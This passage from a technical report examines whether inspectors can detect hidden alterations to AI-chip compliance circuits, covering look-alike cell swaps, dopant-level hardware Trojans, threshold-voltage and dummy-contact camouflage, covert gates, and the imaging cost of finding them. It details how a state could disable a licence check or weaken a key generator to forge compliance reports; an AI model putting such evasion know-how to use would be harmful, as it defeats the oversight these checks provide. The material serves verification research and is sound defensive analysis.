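The new method produced 91 false alarms among about 1.5 million cells on the 28 nm chip. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 62,000, which would take about 1,000 hours to review at one minute each. A compliance circuit of 10,000 cells would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. If look-alike pairs were as common in it as on the 28 nm chip, about 66 of its cells would belong to such pairs, few enough to check with slower techniques. These estimates are extrapolated from one small chip, and the rates on a current AI chip could be very different.

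Imaging would take longer than the analysis. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre at 28 nm. At that speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image the largest AI accelerator dies, which are around 800 square millimetres. Finer features would take even longer, because halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 4 by 4 millimetre chip at 22 nm in less than a day, by surveying it quickly and then returning to the areas of interest at higher resolution. Meeting that goal would reduce the time for a large accelerator to about 50 days, or less with several microscopes or one with many electron beams.

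The computing takes little time in comparison. Dorschel and colleagues ran the whole analysis of the 28 nm chip on a laptop in about a day. Finding the contacts took most of that time. An analyst then spent two to four hours checking the results.

### Why sharper images do not separate every pair

A better microscope or a cleaner laboratory would reduce noise. This would help with cells that differ by one or two contacts, where a blurred spot can decide the result. But if two cell types have contacts in exactly the same places, a cell scores the same against both, and Δ is zero however sharp the image is. Whatever the threshold, the program will then either flag every such cell, which gives the analyst many false alarms, or accept every one and miss any swap.

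The higher average at 28 nm supports the same conclusion. Dorschel and colleagues had averaged out most of the noise by combining 50 examples of each cell, and the 28 nm cells still resembled one another more than those in the older libraries did. They attribute this to tighter packing, which makes the layout more regular by leaving designers less freedom over where to put contacts. They studied only one 28 nm library, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

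Photographing a different layer helps distinguish some pairs of similar-looking cells. At 40 nm, an inverter and a NOR gate that look similar from the back may differ in the lowest metal layer, which an analyst can expose from the front. For the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nm, the researchers expect little or no difference in that layer. Imaging from the front also takes more preparation, and tracing the outlines of wires is harder for software than locating round spots.

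The look-alike cells still differ physically. Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to the published images and the features extracted from them. They note that dopant-sensitive imaging could tell some of the pairs apart, though imaging a whole chip this way would cost much more. They did not try electrical tests. A designer can also avoid the problem by leaving the look-alike cells out of the chip.

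#### A processor that exists only as a layout

To find out how much damage such swaps could do, Dorschel and colleagues produced complete layouts of Ibex, a small processor core based on the open RISC-V instruction set, for the 65 nm and 28 nm processes. Like most processors, Ibex gives trusted software, such as an operating system, more rights than ordinary programs. The researchers then exchanged three XNOR and XOR cells in the 65 nm layout, and two inverters and buffers in the 28 nm layout. In both cases, the circuit that checks a program's rights now approved every request, so any program could read protected memory or bypass the checks on the processor's firmware.

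The contacts and the connections to the lowest metal layers still matched the original, so checking the wiring might not have exposed the change. The result makes it more plausible that a state could disable a compliance circuit by altering only a few gates, because a licence check also ends in a decision to allow or refuse.

Nobody manufactured or photographed either version of the processor. The researchers inferred that the swaps would be invisible from existing images of the same cell types on the four earlier chips. The inference is stronger at 28 nm, where the library contains perfect matches, than at 65 nm, where the most similar pair scored 0.97 and the new method detected many of the swaps. The alteration would also become apparent in use as soon as an ordinary program succeeded in doing something forbidden. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a version activated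 only by a rare trigger would need many more altered cells.

### FinFETs, gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back

All four chips used flat transistors. Current AI chips use FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. The newest processes use gate-all-around transistors, whose gate surrounds the channel completely. Neither Puschner and colleagues nor Dorschel and colleagues tested either type.

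Backside preparation works on FinFET chips. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) ground the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres and used voltage contrast in an SEM to locate the n-wells, the n-type regions that hold PMOS transistors. Xenon difluoride gas then removed the remaining silicon and stopped at the isolation trenches, but it also etched away the fins, and with them the active parts of the transistors. An inspector using this method would therefore need to finish examining any dopants before the etch, or keep another die for that.

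Analysts can still make out individual vias at 10 nm, so the kind of feature that the similarity score depends on remains visible. This does not settle how many look-alike pairs a FinFET library contains. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the number will keep rising as features shrink, but their own data show no steady trend, with one perfect pair in the 90 nm library, none in the 65 nm library and one in the 40 nm library. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found many similar cells in a 55 nm library but no indistinguishable contact patterns. The number may depend largely on how a particular library was drawn.

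Dorschel and colleagues explain that the score can use contact positions taken directly from a factory's library files. They compared all the cell types in a library on a laptop in less than half an hour. If the inspected state handed over the library, the inspector could list the look-alike cells before opening any chips, then check on the silicon that the library files were accurate. The same calculation should work for gate-all-around libraries if contact patterns still differ between cell types and remain visible in the images.

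Power wiring on the back of the chip is a more direct obstacle. In older designs, power and signal wires share the front of the chip. imec, a Belgian chip research institute, estimates that power wiring takes up at least 20 per cent of the routing resources there, and chipmakers are moving it to the back to free that space. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes electron microscopes, warns that the transistors in such chips lie beneath the power network, and that analysts need new procedures and precise delayering to reach them from either side.

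The method of Puschner and colleagues depends on having only silicon behind the transistors. If there is power wiring there, an inspector would first have to remove several layers of metal and insulator without damaging the contacts underneath. This would require the same flat surfaces and careful control of depth as working from the front of the chip. The inspector would also have to image each power layer before removing it, because it is part of the declared layout and could contain undeclared connections.

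## Finding changes made only in the dopants

Comparing a chip with its declared layout relies on contacts, trenches and wires, so it cannot reveal a change that leaves all of them in place. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described a hardware Trojan made only by changing dopants, which they expected imaging to miss. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues photographed changes of the same kind with an ordinary SEM. Their method takes many more images than a normal inspection and does not cover changes to the amount of dopant or to the metal of a transistor's gate.

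Dorschel and colleagues left dopant changes out of their study of look-alike cells, arguing that no practical defence works against an attacker who can alter anything in the factory. An inspector cannot ignore such changes, because the inspected state may control the factory.

### An inverter that always outputs 1

Each transistor sits in a well, a larger region of the opposite type to its source and drain. The chip's wiring holds the PMOS transistor's n-well at the supply voltage and the NMOS transistor's p-well at ground. The junction where n-type and p-type silicon meet lets current through easily in only one direction. Such junctions normally isolate the source and drain from the well.

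Becker and colleagues change both transistors. In the PMOS transistor, they replace the p-type dopant in the source and drain with n-type dopant. Both regions are now the same type as the well, so no junction separates them from it. The output contact, which sits on the drain, is therefore permanently connected through the well to the supply voltage.

A high input would still switch on the NMOS transistor, which would pull the output towards ground. The second change prevents this by placing p-type dopant under the NMOS transistor's source contact. The contact then connects to the p-well instead of the n-type source. This cuts the transistor off from ground, so the output stays at 1 whatever the input.

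| Part of the inverter | Original | Altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS source and drain | p-type in an n-well | n-type in an n-well | Output always joined to the supply |
| NMOS source, under its contact | n-type in a p-well | p-type in a p-well | Path to ground cut |
| NMOS drain | n-type in a p-well | No change | None |
| Wires, contacts, transistor gates and wells | As declared | No change | None |

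The factory can change the dopants without extra manufacturing steps. It already applies the two dopants through separate masks, and only the openings in those masks change.

The new combinations are also not suspicious in themselves, because every ordinary chip contains n-type regions in n-wells and p-type regions in p-wells. These regions, called well taps, connect the wells to the supply and ground. An inspector would have to notice a tap where a transistor should be.

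The declared layout can help, because a complete layout file includes the shapes of the dopant masks. If the state altered the chip but not the file, the dopants on the chip would not match the file. If it altered both, software that reads the dopant layers when extracting a netlist from the file should find that the inverter's output never changes. An inspector should therefore ask for those layers and check them in the file before measuring the chip.

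### A random-number generator with 32 unpredictable bits

To show that such small changes could do serious damage, Becker and colleagues applied them to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use these numbers as cryptographic keys, which are secure only if nobody can guess them.

The last stage of the generator stores two 128-bit values, K and c. To produce an output r, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with AES, a standard cipher, using K as the key:

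c ← c + 1, then r = AES_K(c)

Two more encryptions then update K and c, and a source of physical noise regularly supplies new random values. Anyone who knows neither K nor c has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing r.

Each bit of K and c is stored in a small circuit called a flip-flop. By changing dopants, the researchers made flip-flops that always output the same bit, and used them to fix all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c. For someone who knows the fixed bits, the output then has only 2ⁿ possible values. With n = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to try them all. To anyone else the numbers still look random, because AES turns nearly identical inputs into unrelated outputs. With n = 32, the altered generator passed every test in the statistical suite published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

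Each altered flip-flop differs from a normal one in four of its 32 transistors. With n = 32, the whole change affects 224 flip-flops and 896 transistors. The other transistors in those flip-flops still switch normally, so power consumption stays similar.

The altered generator also passed its self-test. Every time the chip powers up, the generator processes a known sequence and condenses 512 bits of output into a 32-bit checksum, which it compares with a stored value. Many outputs share the same checksum, and the researchers found fixed bits that gave the expected one. The self-test could still detect ordinary manufacturing faults, so it would appear to work normally. It was the circuit's only electrical test because Intel, to protect the generator's secrets, had left out the usual test wiring. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*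 (2015) proposes changes to self-tests that would counter this weakness. If a treaty's compliance circuit signed its reports with a key from such a generator, the reports could be forged.

#### A leak that leaves every output correct

The second example changes no outputs. Becker and colleagues altered two gates in a circuit that performs part of AES encryption. The circuit used a design style intended to stop anyone from learning the key by measuring the chip's power consumption. After the change, one combination of inputs opened a weak path between the power supply and ground. They calculated that this raised the energy used by the surrounding AND gate from about 68 to about 121 femtojoules. In simulations, someone who knew about the path could recover the key from the power consumption. Functional testing cannot find a Trojan like this, so an inspector would have to examine the dopants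 or know what to look for in power measurements.

#### Why the researchers expected imaging to fail

Becker and colleagues created both Trojans only as layouts and simulations, so they did not try to photograph an altered chip. They were confident the changes would be hard to detect, partly because commercial camouflage already used similar dopant changes to defeat reverse engineering. They accepted that a dedicated setup might eventually identify dopant types, but thought this impractical for millions of transistors made in a small process.

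Many methods of finding Trojans compare a suspect chip with a "golden" one known to be clean. The researchers also concluded that these methods have nothing to compare with if imaging cannot show that any chip is clean.

### Dopant types show at the contact layer

Sugawara and colleagues, from Mitsubishi Electric and Ritsumeikan University, tested the assumption. They polished a chip down to its contact layer, which exposed the ends of the metal plugs, and examined it with passive voltage contrast. Failure analysts already used this technique to locate faults in chips.

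#### How a contact's brightness depends on the silicon below

At certain beam voltages, an SEM knocks more electrons out of a surface than it fires in, so the surface becomes positively charged. The charge pulls some of those electrons back before they reach the detector, which makes the spot look darker in the image.

Electrons can also flow up into the contact from the silicon below and cancel some of the charge. The more electrons a contact receives, the lower its voltage stays and the brighter it looks. This supply depends on how much conductive silicon the contact can reach before a junction blocks the current. The test chip had a p-type substrate, the silicon beneath all the wells, which gives the following order of brightness.

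| Silicon under the contact | Usual role | Where electrons can come from | Brightness at 6,000× and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-type in a p-well | Well tap | The p-well and the whole substrate | White |
| n-type in an n-well | Well tap | The n-well | Light grey |
| p-type in an n-well | PMOS source or drain | The n-well, through a junction | Dark grey |
| n-type in a p-well | NMOS source or drain | Little more than the doped region itself | Black |

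If the altered inverter behaved the same way, its PMOS contacts would change from dark to light grey and its NMOS source contact from black to white.

#### The 180 nm test chip

The Japanese company Rohm made the chip in a 180 nm process. It contained dopant-programmable cells, which Shiozaki, Hori and Fujino had developed to prevent reverse engineering (*Diffusion Programmable Device*, 2014). These cells rely on the same principle as the Trojan, so they could stand in for it.

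Each cell is a lookup table with two inputs. It stores four bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit that the inputs select. One visible layout can therefore perform any of 16 functions. Shiozaki and colleagues confirmed by experiment that cells set to AND, OR, XOR and XNOR worked.

Dopants set each stored bit. If the regions in both wells are n-type, the bit connects to the supply through the n-well and reads as 1. If both are p-type, it connects to ground through the p-well and reads as 0. An analyst who can tell n-type from p-type under the contacts can work out the cell's function.

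The chip held ten different configurations, with ten copies of each. Sugawara and colleagues photographed them with several instruments and settings.

| Instrument | Magnification | What the images separated |
|---|---|---|
| Optical microscope | 100× | Almost nothing |
| SEM | 400× | None of the four combinations |
| SEM | 1,500× | p-type in an n-well (white) from the other three (black) |
| SEM | 6,000× to 30,000× | All four combinations |
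| Focused ion beam, which scans with ions instead of electrons | 12,000× | Some combinations, enough to detect the hidden circuits |

A magnification of 1,500× should be enough to read a dopant-programmable cell, because the n-well contact for each bit looks white for a 0 and black for a 1. It should also show the change to the PMOS transistor in the altered inverter. It would not show the change to the NMOS transistor, because n-type and p-type contacts in a p-well both look black at this magnification.

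The amount of available silicon does not fully explain these results. Contacts on p-type silicon in a p-well were the brightest at high magnification but black at 1,500×. An inspector therefore could not safely use one setting's brightness scale for another, and would do better to calibrate each set of images on contacts of known type, such as the well taps on the same chip. A contact that does not conduct can also look dark, whatever the dopant beneath it.

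### Up to sixteen times as many images

Distinguishing all four combinations requires four times the magnification needed to distinguish one. Each image then covers a sixteenth of the area, so Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the contact layer requires up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. The inspector also has to expose the contact layer, which isn't necessary when analyzing only the metal wiring.

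The journal version, *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits*, estimates how many images are needed for an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates, a count that weights each cell by its size relative to a simple gate. The circuit occupies 0.41 square millimetres at 180 nm and needs about 77 images at 1,500× magnification, or 5.16 per thousand gates. At 6,000×, it would need about 1,230.

The same ratio gives a rough idea of the work on a modern chip, if magnification rises as features shrink so that each image still covers the same number of gates. The times assume ten seconds per image on one microscope.

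| Circuit | Images at the lower magnification | Images at the higher magnification | Time at the higher magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance circuit of 10,000 gates | About 50 | About 830 | 2.3 hours |
| Chip with a billion gates | About 5 million | About 83 million | 26 years |

Fifty microscopes could finish the larger job in about six months, not counting preparation and analysis. These figures are extrapolated from a 180 nm process and assume that the contrast would still be visible at much smaller sizes, which the experiment did not test.

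Because of this difference in scale, people can accept the result of Sugawara and colleagues and still regard dopant changes as a serious threat. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* says that advanced imaging could in theory find the Trojan, but that this is extremely difficult in practice for large designs made with the latest technology. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues still cited the cost of imaging an entire die this way. Both objections are weak for a compliance circuit whose location the inspector knows.

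The experiment was also easier than an inspection in some ways, because the cells stood in a regular array and the researchers knew which functions the chip contained. They did not have a second team search a large circuit for a few altered transistors, a kind of test that Puschner and colleagues later ran with swapped cells, so the rate of misses and false alarms is unknown. An inspector does know what to expect, though. If the declared layout includes the dopant masks, software could predict the brightness of every contact and flag any that differ.

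Some dopant changes might not alter the brightness of a contact. In their power-leak example, Becker and colleagues weakened several PMOS transistors by doping only part of the usual area, which makes each transistor effectively narrower. A contact on the doped part would still sit on p-type silicon in an n-well. They also shorted other transistors in the same gates to the supply by changing the dopant type, and passive voltage contrast should reveal those. A Trojan that relied only on weakened transistors could be harder to find.

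#### Good for finding Trojans, bad for protecting designs

Sugawara and colleagues describe Trojan detection and circuit camouflage as a game between a hider and a seeker. An attacker at the factory hides a Trojan from the chip's vendor, while a designer hides a camouflaged circuit from reverse engineers. The physics is the same in both cases, so a method that exposes Trojans also exposes trade secrets. The researchers called their result good news for Trojan detection and bad news for protection against reverse engineering, and left open whether any technique could serve both aims.

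The same conflict could give an inspected state an honest reason to refuse dopant imaging. Limiting the imaging to an agreed block would reduce its cost and the amount of commercial information it exposes.

### Gates whose function depends on threshold voltage

A designer can also keep the same dopant type but change how much goes into the channel, which shifts the threshold voltage. Zilog's traps in the Z80 worked this way. Different thresholds on one chip are normal. Many commercial processes offer a low threshold to make transistors faster and a high one to reduce the current that leaks through them when they are off.

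In *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, Mera Collantes, El Massad and Garg (2016) designed a gate that works as OR when its transistors have a low threshold voltage and as AND when they have a high one. Both versions have the same layout.

AND and OR give the same output when their two inputs are equal, so the threshold matters only when the inputs differ. In that case, the signal passes through a chain of NMOS transistors, and each one lowers the voltage by about one threshold. After n ideal transistors, the signal has fallen from the supply voltage V_DD to

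V = V_DD − n × V_th

where V_th is the threshold voltage. In simulations of a 22 nm process with a 1 volt supply, the signal reached 0.45 volts with low-threshold transistors and only 0.11 volts with high-threshold ones. The next part of the gate switches at a voltage between these two, so it treats the first as 1 and the second as 0. A circuit with k such gates has up to 2ᵏ possible functions.

*Threshold Voltage-Defined Switches for Programmable Gates* (Iyengar and Ghosh, 2015) describes a related design that can perform eight functions, including NAND, NOR, XOR and inversion. Mera Collantes and colleagues object that it needs extra, precisely controlled voltages on the chip. If so, an inspector might notice the wiring that supplies them.

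#### Recognising a gate without reading it

Mera Collantes and colleagues argue that the method of Sugawara and colleagues would not work on their gate, because both versions of the gate have the same dopant type. They did not manufacture the gate or try to image it, but their argument fits the physics, since a contact's brightness depends mainly on the junctions between n-type and p-type silicon.

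They also acknowledge that the gate can be identified in other ways, since heavily and lightly doped silicon can etch at different rates and the two versions of the gate differ in speed and power consumption. This kind of etch revealed most of the suspected traps in the Z80, although that chip's transistors were far larger than today's.

The gate also has drawbacks. In simulation it was four to five times slower than comparable gates. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the gates in a benchmark circuit, its delay rose by about 73 per cent and its power use by about 31 per cent. The gate works only in circuits where a clock signal resets each gate before use, which excludes the ordinary CMOS style of most digital logic. A state that wanted to alter a single licence check could accept these drawbacks more easily than one that wanted to disguise a whole accelerator.

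The design contains 13 transistors plus its inverters, while an ordinary CMOS AND gate needs only six in total. An inspector who could not tell the gate's function from an image should still be able to see that it is not an ordinary AND or OR gate. The inspector could then ask the state to explain it and select it for slower tests. This would not help with an ordinary-looking cell whose behaviour depends on an unusual threshold.

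*Gate Camouflaging Using Reconfigurable ISFET-Based Threshold Voltage Defined Logic* (2023) points out that to read a threshold-dependent gate physically, an analyst has to measure every transistor in it that affects its function. The paper also proposes gates that a designer can program after manufacture. The dopants and the factory's records would not be enough to determine what such a gate does, so the inspector would also need to know how and when the state programmed it.

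### Fins and nanosheets move the threshold into the gate metal

The channels of the newest transistors are too small for dopants to set the threshold voltage reliably. *Carrier Mapping in Sub-2nm Node Nanosheet Transistors with Scanning Spreading Resistance Microscopy* (Pondini, Eyben and colleagues, 2026) examines gate-all-around transistors whose channels are silicon sheets 12 nm long, 18 nm wide and 5.5 nm thick. A sheet of this size contains about 59,000 silicon atoms and, at a doping level of 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, would hold about one dopant atom on average. Some channels would have none and others two or three, so transistors of the same design would switch at different voltages.

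Manufacturers instead set the threshold of FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors largely through the gate stack, the thin layers of metal and insulator that surround the channel. Changing a metal or the thickness of a layer shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Anyone who disguised a gate in a current AI chip by changing thresholds would therefore probably alter the gate stack. This is an inference, because the gates that Mera Collantes and colleagues simulated rely on doping. A map of the dopants, however detailed, would not reveal a change to the gate stack.

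Changing the dopant type is still possible in these transistors because their sources and drains need heavy doping, but it may leave more evidence than it did at 180 nm. Many FinFET processes grow the PMOS source and drain from a mixture of silicon and germanium, while Pondini and colleagues describe NMOS sources and drains of phosphorus-doped silicon. In such a process, swapping the type would also change the material, so an instrument that detects germanium could find the swap without measuring dopants. This too is an inference from how the transistors are made.

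#### Instruments that can examine a few transistors

*Multi-Length-Scale Dopants Analysis of an Image Sensor* (2025) states that no single instrument can measure small amounts of dopant in advanced devices at the necessary resolution. The table combines that paper's assessment with one by Pondini and colleagues, and adds electrical probing.

| Method | What it measures | How much it can examine | Main limitation |
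|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary ion mass spectrometry with a focused ion beam | Which dopants are present | Large areas, with detail below 20 nm | Shows amounts only with reference samples |
| Scanning spreading resistance microscopy | Electrically active dopants | A few transistors in a polished cross-section | Needs a very smooth surface and fragile probes |
| Transmission electron microscopy with energy-loss analysis | Chemical composition, at atomic resolution | A very thin slice | Misses low concentrations of dopant |
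| Atom probe tomography | Positions of individual atoms | One transistor or part of one | Neighbouring materials can distort the result |
| Nanoprobing, with fine needles on a transistor's contacts | Electrical behaviour | One transistor at a time | Slow, and needs exposed contacts |

For a suspected change in the gate stack, transmission electron microscopy and nanoprobing look the most useful. The microscope could show an unexpected metal or layer thickness. Nanoprobing could measure the threshold by raising the gate voltage until current flows, even if the inspector doesn't know what caused it to change. Atom probe tomography works poorly when materials that evaporate at very different rates lie next to each other. Pondini and colleagues consider this a particular problem for nanosheets embedded in several metals and insulators.

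Mass spectrometry covers a larger area than the other methods in the table. It doesn't give exact quantities, but that matters less when the inspector only wants to know whether a region contains boron or phosphorus. A resolution just below 20 nm would still be marginal for the devices that Pondini and colleagues studied. The gates in those devices are 12 nm long and repeat every 45 nm, which leaves 33 nm between them for the source or drain and its insulation.

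#### Mapping active dopants in a 5.5 nm channel

Pondini and colleagues, at imec and KU Leuven, made the first maps of charge carriers inside nanosheet channels 5.5 nm thick. They used scanning spreading resistance microscopy, which presses a diamond tip against the silicon so hard that a tiny pocket beneath it becomes metallic. The current through the tip then depends on the resistance of the nearby silicon, which falls as the number of active dopants rises. A 2025 review from imec, *The enduring legacy of scanning spreading resistance microscopy*, describes the method as a staple of chip manufacturing laboratories after 30 years of development.

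The team first polished a cross-section at an angle of less than one degree, so that the surface cut through different transistors at different depths. They avoided cutting with an ion beam because even a weak one can destroy the crystal structure of the top 5 nm of silicon, which is about the thickness of the channel. They then measured the surface in dry argon with a sharp tip. At a force of 1.2 micronewtons, the end of the tip broke off and the image blurred. A new tip pressed down at about 0.32 micronewtons produced a clear map.

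They then compared transistors with and without an extra 1.5 seconds of heating at 950 °C. The maps showed that phosphorus had spread further towards the channel in the heated sample, which agreed with computer simulations. The instrument could not measure exact concentrations in structures this small, but it could compare samples measured under the same conditions. An inspector could similarly use it to compare a suspect transistor with one of the same declared type elsewhere on the chip.

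The transistors in this study were in a purpose-built test structure with an electrical contact on the back. To apply the method to a finished AI chip, inspectors would have to find one particular transistor beneath the wiring, cut through it precisely and make a new electrical contact. They could use the method to help settle a dispute about a few gates, but not to search a whole chip.

Preparing the sample can also hide the evidence. *A Strategic Review of a Novel Sample Preparation Method for Dopant Profiling* (Adhikari, Kaszuba and colleagues, 2022) describes work at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries using scanning capacitance microscopy, the dopant-mapping method that Torrance and James preferred. A 45 nm transistor showed no dopant signal after ion-beam preparation, and the signal appeared only after three minutes of gentler milling with argon. An inspector who found no signal would need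 to rule out this kind of damage before concluding anything about the dopants.

### Voltage contrast on the latest processes

Voltage contrast is still used on much smaller transistors than those Sugawara and colleagues examined. *Voltage Contrast Within Electron Microscopy* (Vickers, Freeman and Leslie, 2023) includes an SEM image of a commercial FinFET chip made on a process below 10 nm. The chip was opened from the back, and individual fins are visible. The paper also describes using voltage contrast to follow signals at up to 2 GHz in working chips.

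*High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging*, presented at a failure-analysis conference in October 2026, describes a machine that combines ion milling with an SEM. The sample isn't exposed to air between delayering and imaging, which would contaminate the surface and spoil the contrast. The machine produced clear voltage-contrast images of a memory circuit with few artefacts. Cleaner images should mean fewer false alarms for inspectors, but the work was about finding shorts and insulation failures, not identifying dopants.

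*SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) reports on gate-all-around circuits made in a 2 nm process. In active voltage contrast, the analyst applies a voltage to part of the circuit instead of relying on the charge from the beam. The engineers combined it with nanoprobing and with a method that detects faint light from faulty circuits. In three failed circuits, including a chain of 100 inverters, they located the failure site and then cut a cross-section there to find the cause. An inspector could follow the same sequence for a suspicious gate. But the engineers knew from the start that their circuits had failed, whereas a hidden change may cause no failure until someone uses it.

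The 180 nm experiment separated all four combinations of dopant and well, and none of this work repeats that at an advanced process. The closest result is on the 10 nm chip examined from the back, where voltage contrast located the n-wells. Locating wells is easier than identifying the dopant under each contact, because a well can hold many transistors.

Newer chip structures could also weaken the effect. The brightness differences at 180 nm arose because contacts drew charge from wells and a thick substrate. An inspector who works from the back removes much of that silicon, and chips with power wiring on the back already have little of it. It is unknown whether the four combinations would still look different. The inspector could find out by imaging ordinary transistors and well taps on a sample chip and confirming their dopants with a slower instrument, before relying on voltage contrast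 to check the rest of the block.

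## Finding contacts that do not conduct and inputs that do nothing

A contact can sit on correctly doped silicon and still carry no current if a thin film of insulator interrupts its metal plug. Such a contact, called a dummy contact, looks complete from above and below, and the chip still matches the declared pattern of contacts and wires. Some camouflaged gates contain so many dummy contacts that they no longer look like ordinary cells. Covert gates need only a few, together with a change in dopants, and still look like standard cells.

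The University of Florida group that designed covert gates tested them under an SEM in 2019 and 2021 and could not reliably pick out the altered parts. But the group's figures may show a weak difference, and neither experiment included cutting a contact open to look inside.

### A cell with 19 contacts and three possible functions

In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Michael Sam, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri published the best-known design based on dummy contacts, a cell that can work as NAND, NOR or XOR. Farheen, Botero and colleagues, in *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier*, count 19 contacts in it. The cell has enough transistors for all three functions, and the factory selects a function by making some contacts real and others dummy. A real contact is a solid tungsten plug. In a dummy contact, a thin layer of silicon dioxide separates the transistor from the metal.

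An analyst who can't tell real contacts from dummy ones has three candidates for each cell camouflaged this way. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* gives the example of a circuit with two such cells, which has nine possible readings. An inspector who knew which contacts are real in each version of the cell could always tell the three versions apart by checking two suitably chosen contacts instead of all 19.

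#### What the disguise costs

Later papers give different figures for this cell's area and power. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Best of Both Worlds*, report 4 times the area and 5.5 times the power of an ordinary two-input NAND. Sinanoglu worked on both papers. Shakya and colleagues give the same figures twice, with 1.6 times the delay, but their introduction swaps area and power, giving 5.5 times the area and 4 times the power.

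Patnaik and colleagues also estimate that camouflaging half of a design increases both its area and its power by about 150 per cent, averaged over a set of benchmark circuits. The area figure is consistent with the size of the camouflaged cell, because if half the gates become four times as large and the rest stay the same, the average gate is 2.5 times its original size.

Other estimates are much higher. According to *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020), Rajendran and colleagues saw increases of about 60 per cent in area, 40 per cent in power and 30 per cent in delay after camouflaging only 5 per cent of the gates in one benchmark. An earlier version, *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2017), scales these figures up to half the gates, giving increases of 600, 400 and 300 per cent. But that benchmark has only about 3,500 gates, and the size of the cells alone would account for an increase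 in area of only 15 per cent. The estimate of 150 per cent is a better guide to a large chip, though it too comes from simulated layouts.

These overheads make the cell a poor way to deceive an inspector who holds the declared layout. A cell four times the size of a NAND can't pass for one, so the inspected state would have to declare it as something else, and the inspector could then ask what it does. The extra area also limits how much of an accelerator a state could disguise this way. A die at the maximum size a factory can print would have room for only about 40 per cent as much logic if half its gates were camouflaged. This estimate is an inference from the older benchmarks.

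### A NAND that works as an inverter

Covert gates avoid most of this overhead. One example is the NAND gate from the beginning of the report, which works as an inverter because its input B is disabled.

Two altered transistors produce this effect. The NMOS transistor on B always conducts, and the PMOS transistor on B never does. In a covert NOR, the PMOS transistor on B is the one that always conducts, and the NMOS transistor never does.

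To make a transistor that is always on, the factory heavily dopes a shallow layer of the channel with the same type of dopant as the source and drain. Current can then flow whether the input is 0 or 1. To make one that is always off, the factory puts insulating films in the gate and source contacts. It leaves the drain contact conducting because the neighbouring transistor shares it.

Both changes are necessary. If only the NMOS transistor were altered, setting A to 1 and B to 0 would open a path from the supply to ground, and the resulting current could reveal the gate. Making both changes removes that path, so Shakya and colleagues conclude that measuring leakage current would not expose a covert gate. But because the gate has both changes, an inspector can identify it by finding either the doped channel or a dummy contact.

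#### Why every gate becomes suspect

A rival who finds the 19-contact cell on a chip knows which gates to investigate further. Covert gates can't be picked out this way, so the rival has to suspect every gate with more than one input. In one benchmark circuit that Shakya and colleagues used, camouflaging 5 per cent of the gates with the older kind of cell would leave about 690 to investigate. If the circuit might contain covert gates, the rival would have to investigate all 13,758.

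An inspector has the same difficulty. If the layout shows a NAND gate and the chip contains a covert gate in its place, the contacts, trenches and wires all match, so the cell-by-cell comparison finds no difference. Random sampling helps little when the state needs to alter only a few gates. An inspector would have to examine 9,000 gates in a block of 10,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single covert gate.

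Intact contacts do not prove that a transistor can switch. The patent by Chow, Clark and Baukus describes a transistor that stays off because of a region of opposite dopant beside the source or drain. Shakya and colleagues doubt that this would work well in newer processes, because the factory would have to align the region extremely precisely and the junction would probably leak. However, a state with its own factory might accept some leakage in a handful of gates.

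#### Three extra masks and little extra area

Shakya and colleagues estimate that covert gates require three masks beyond the normal set. Becker and colleagues' dopant Trojan needed no extra masks, only different openings in masks the factory already used. An inspector could look for the covert gates' additional masks and process steps in production records, although the suspect supplies those records.

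Inspectors can learn much less from the finished chip. Shakya and colleagues simulated covert gates with a simplified model of a 90 nm process. The table compares their covert NAND with three older designs, using figures from their survey.

| Camouflaged cell | Compared with | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy contacts (NAND, NOR or XOR) | Ordinary NAND | 4× | 5.5× | 1.6× |
| Threshold voltage set after manufacture | Ordinary gate | 7.3× | 9.2× | 6.6× |
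| Dopant type | Ordinary version of part of an AES circuit | 7.1× | 6.5× | 3.1× |
| Covert NAND used as an inverter | Smallest ordinary inverter | 1.7× | 3.0× when switching | 0.4× |

The covert NAND is faster than the smallest inverter because its transistors are larger. Compared with a larger inverter from the same library, it takes up slightly less area and uses less power, but is about a third slower.

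The researchers then converted a fifth of the inverters in seven benchmark circuits into covert gates. Area rose by less than 1 per cent, and power changed by less than 2 per cent in either direction. Delay rose by 0 to 30 per cent, depending partly on whether the covert gates lay on the slowest path through the circuit. They also gave one or two dummy inputs to about half the gates in one circuit, which added 19 per cent to its area and 53 per cent to its delay.

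An inspector therefore can't expect a few covert gates to make a chip noticeably larger or hotter. A slow path would be a better clue, but only if the inspector knew how fast the design should run without those gates.

### A doped channel that looks like any other

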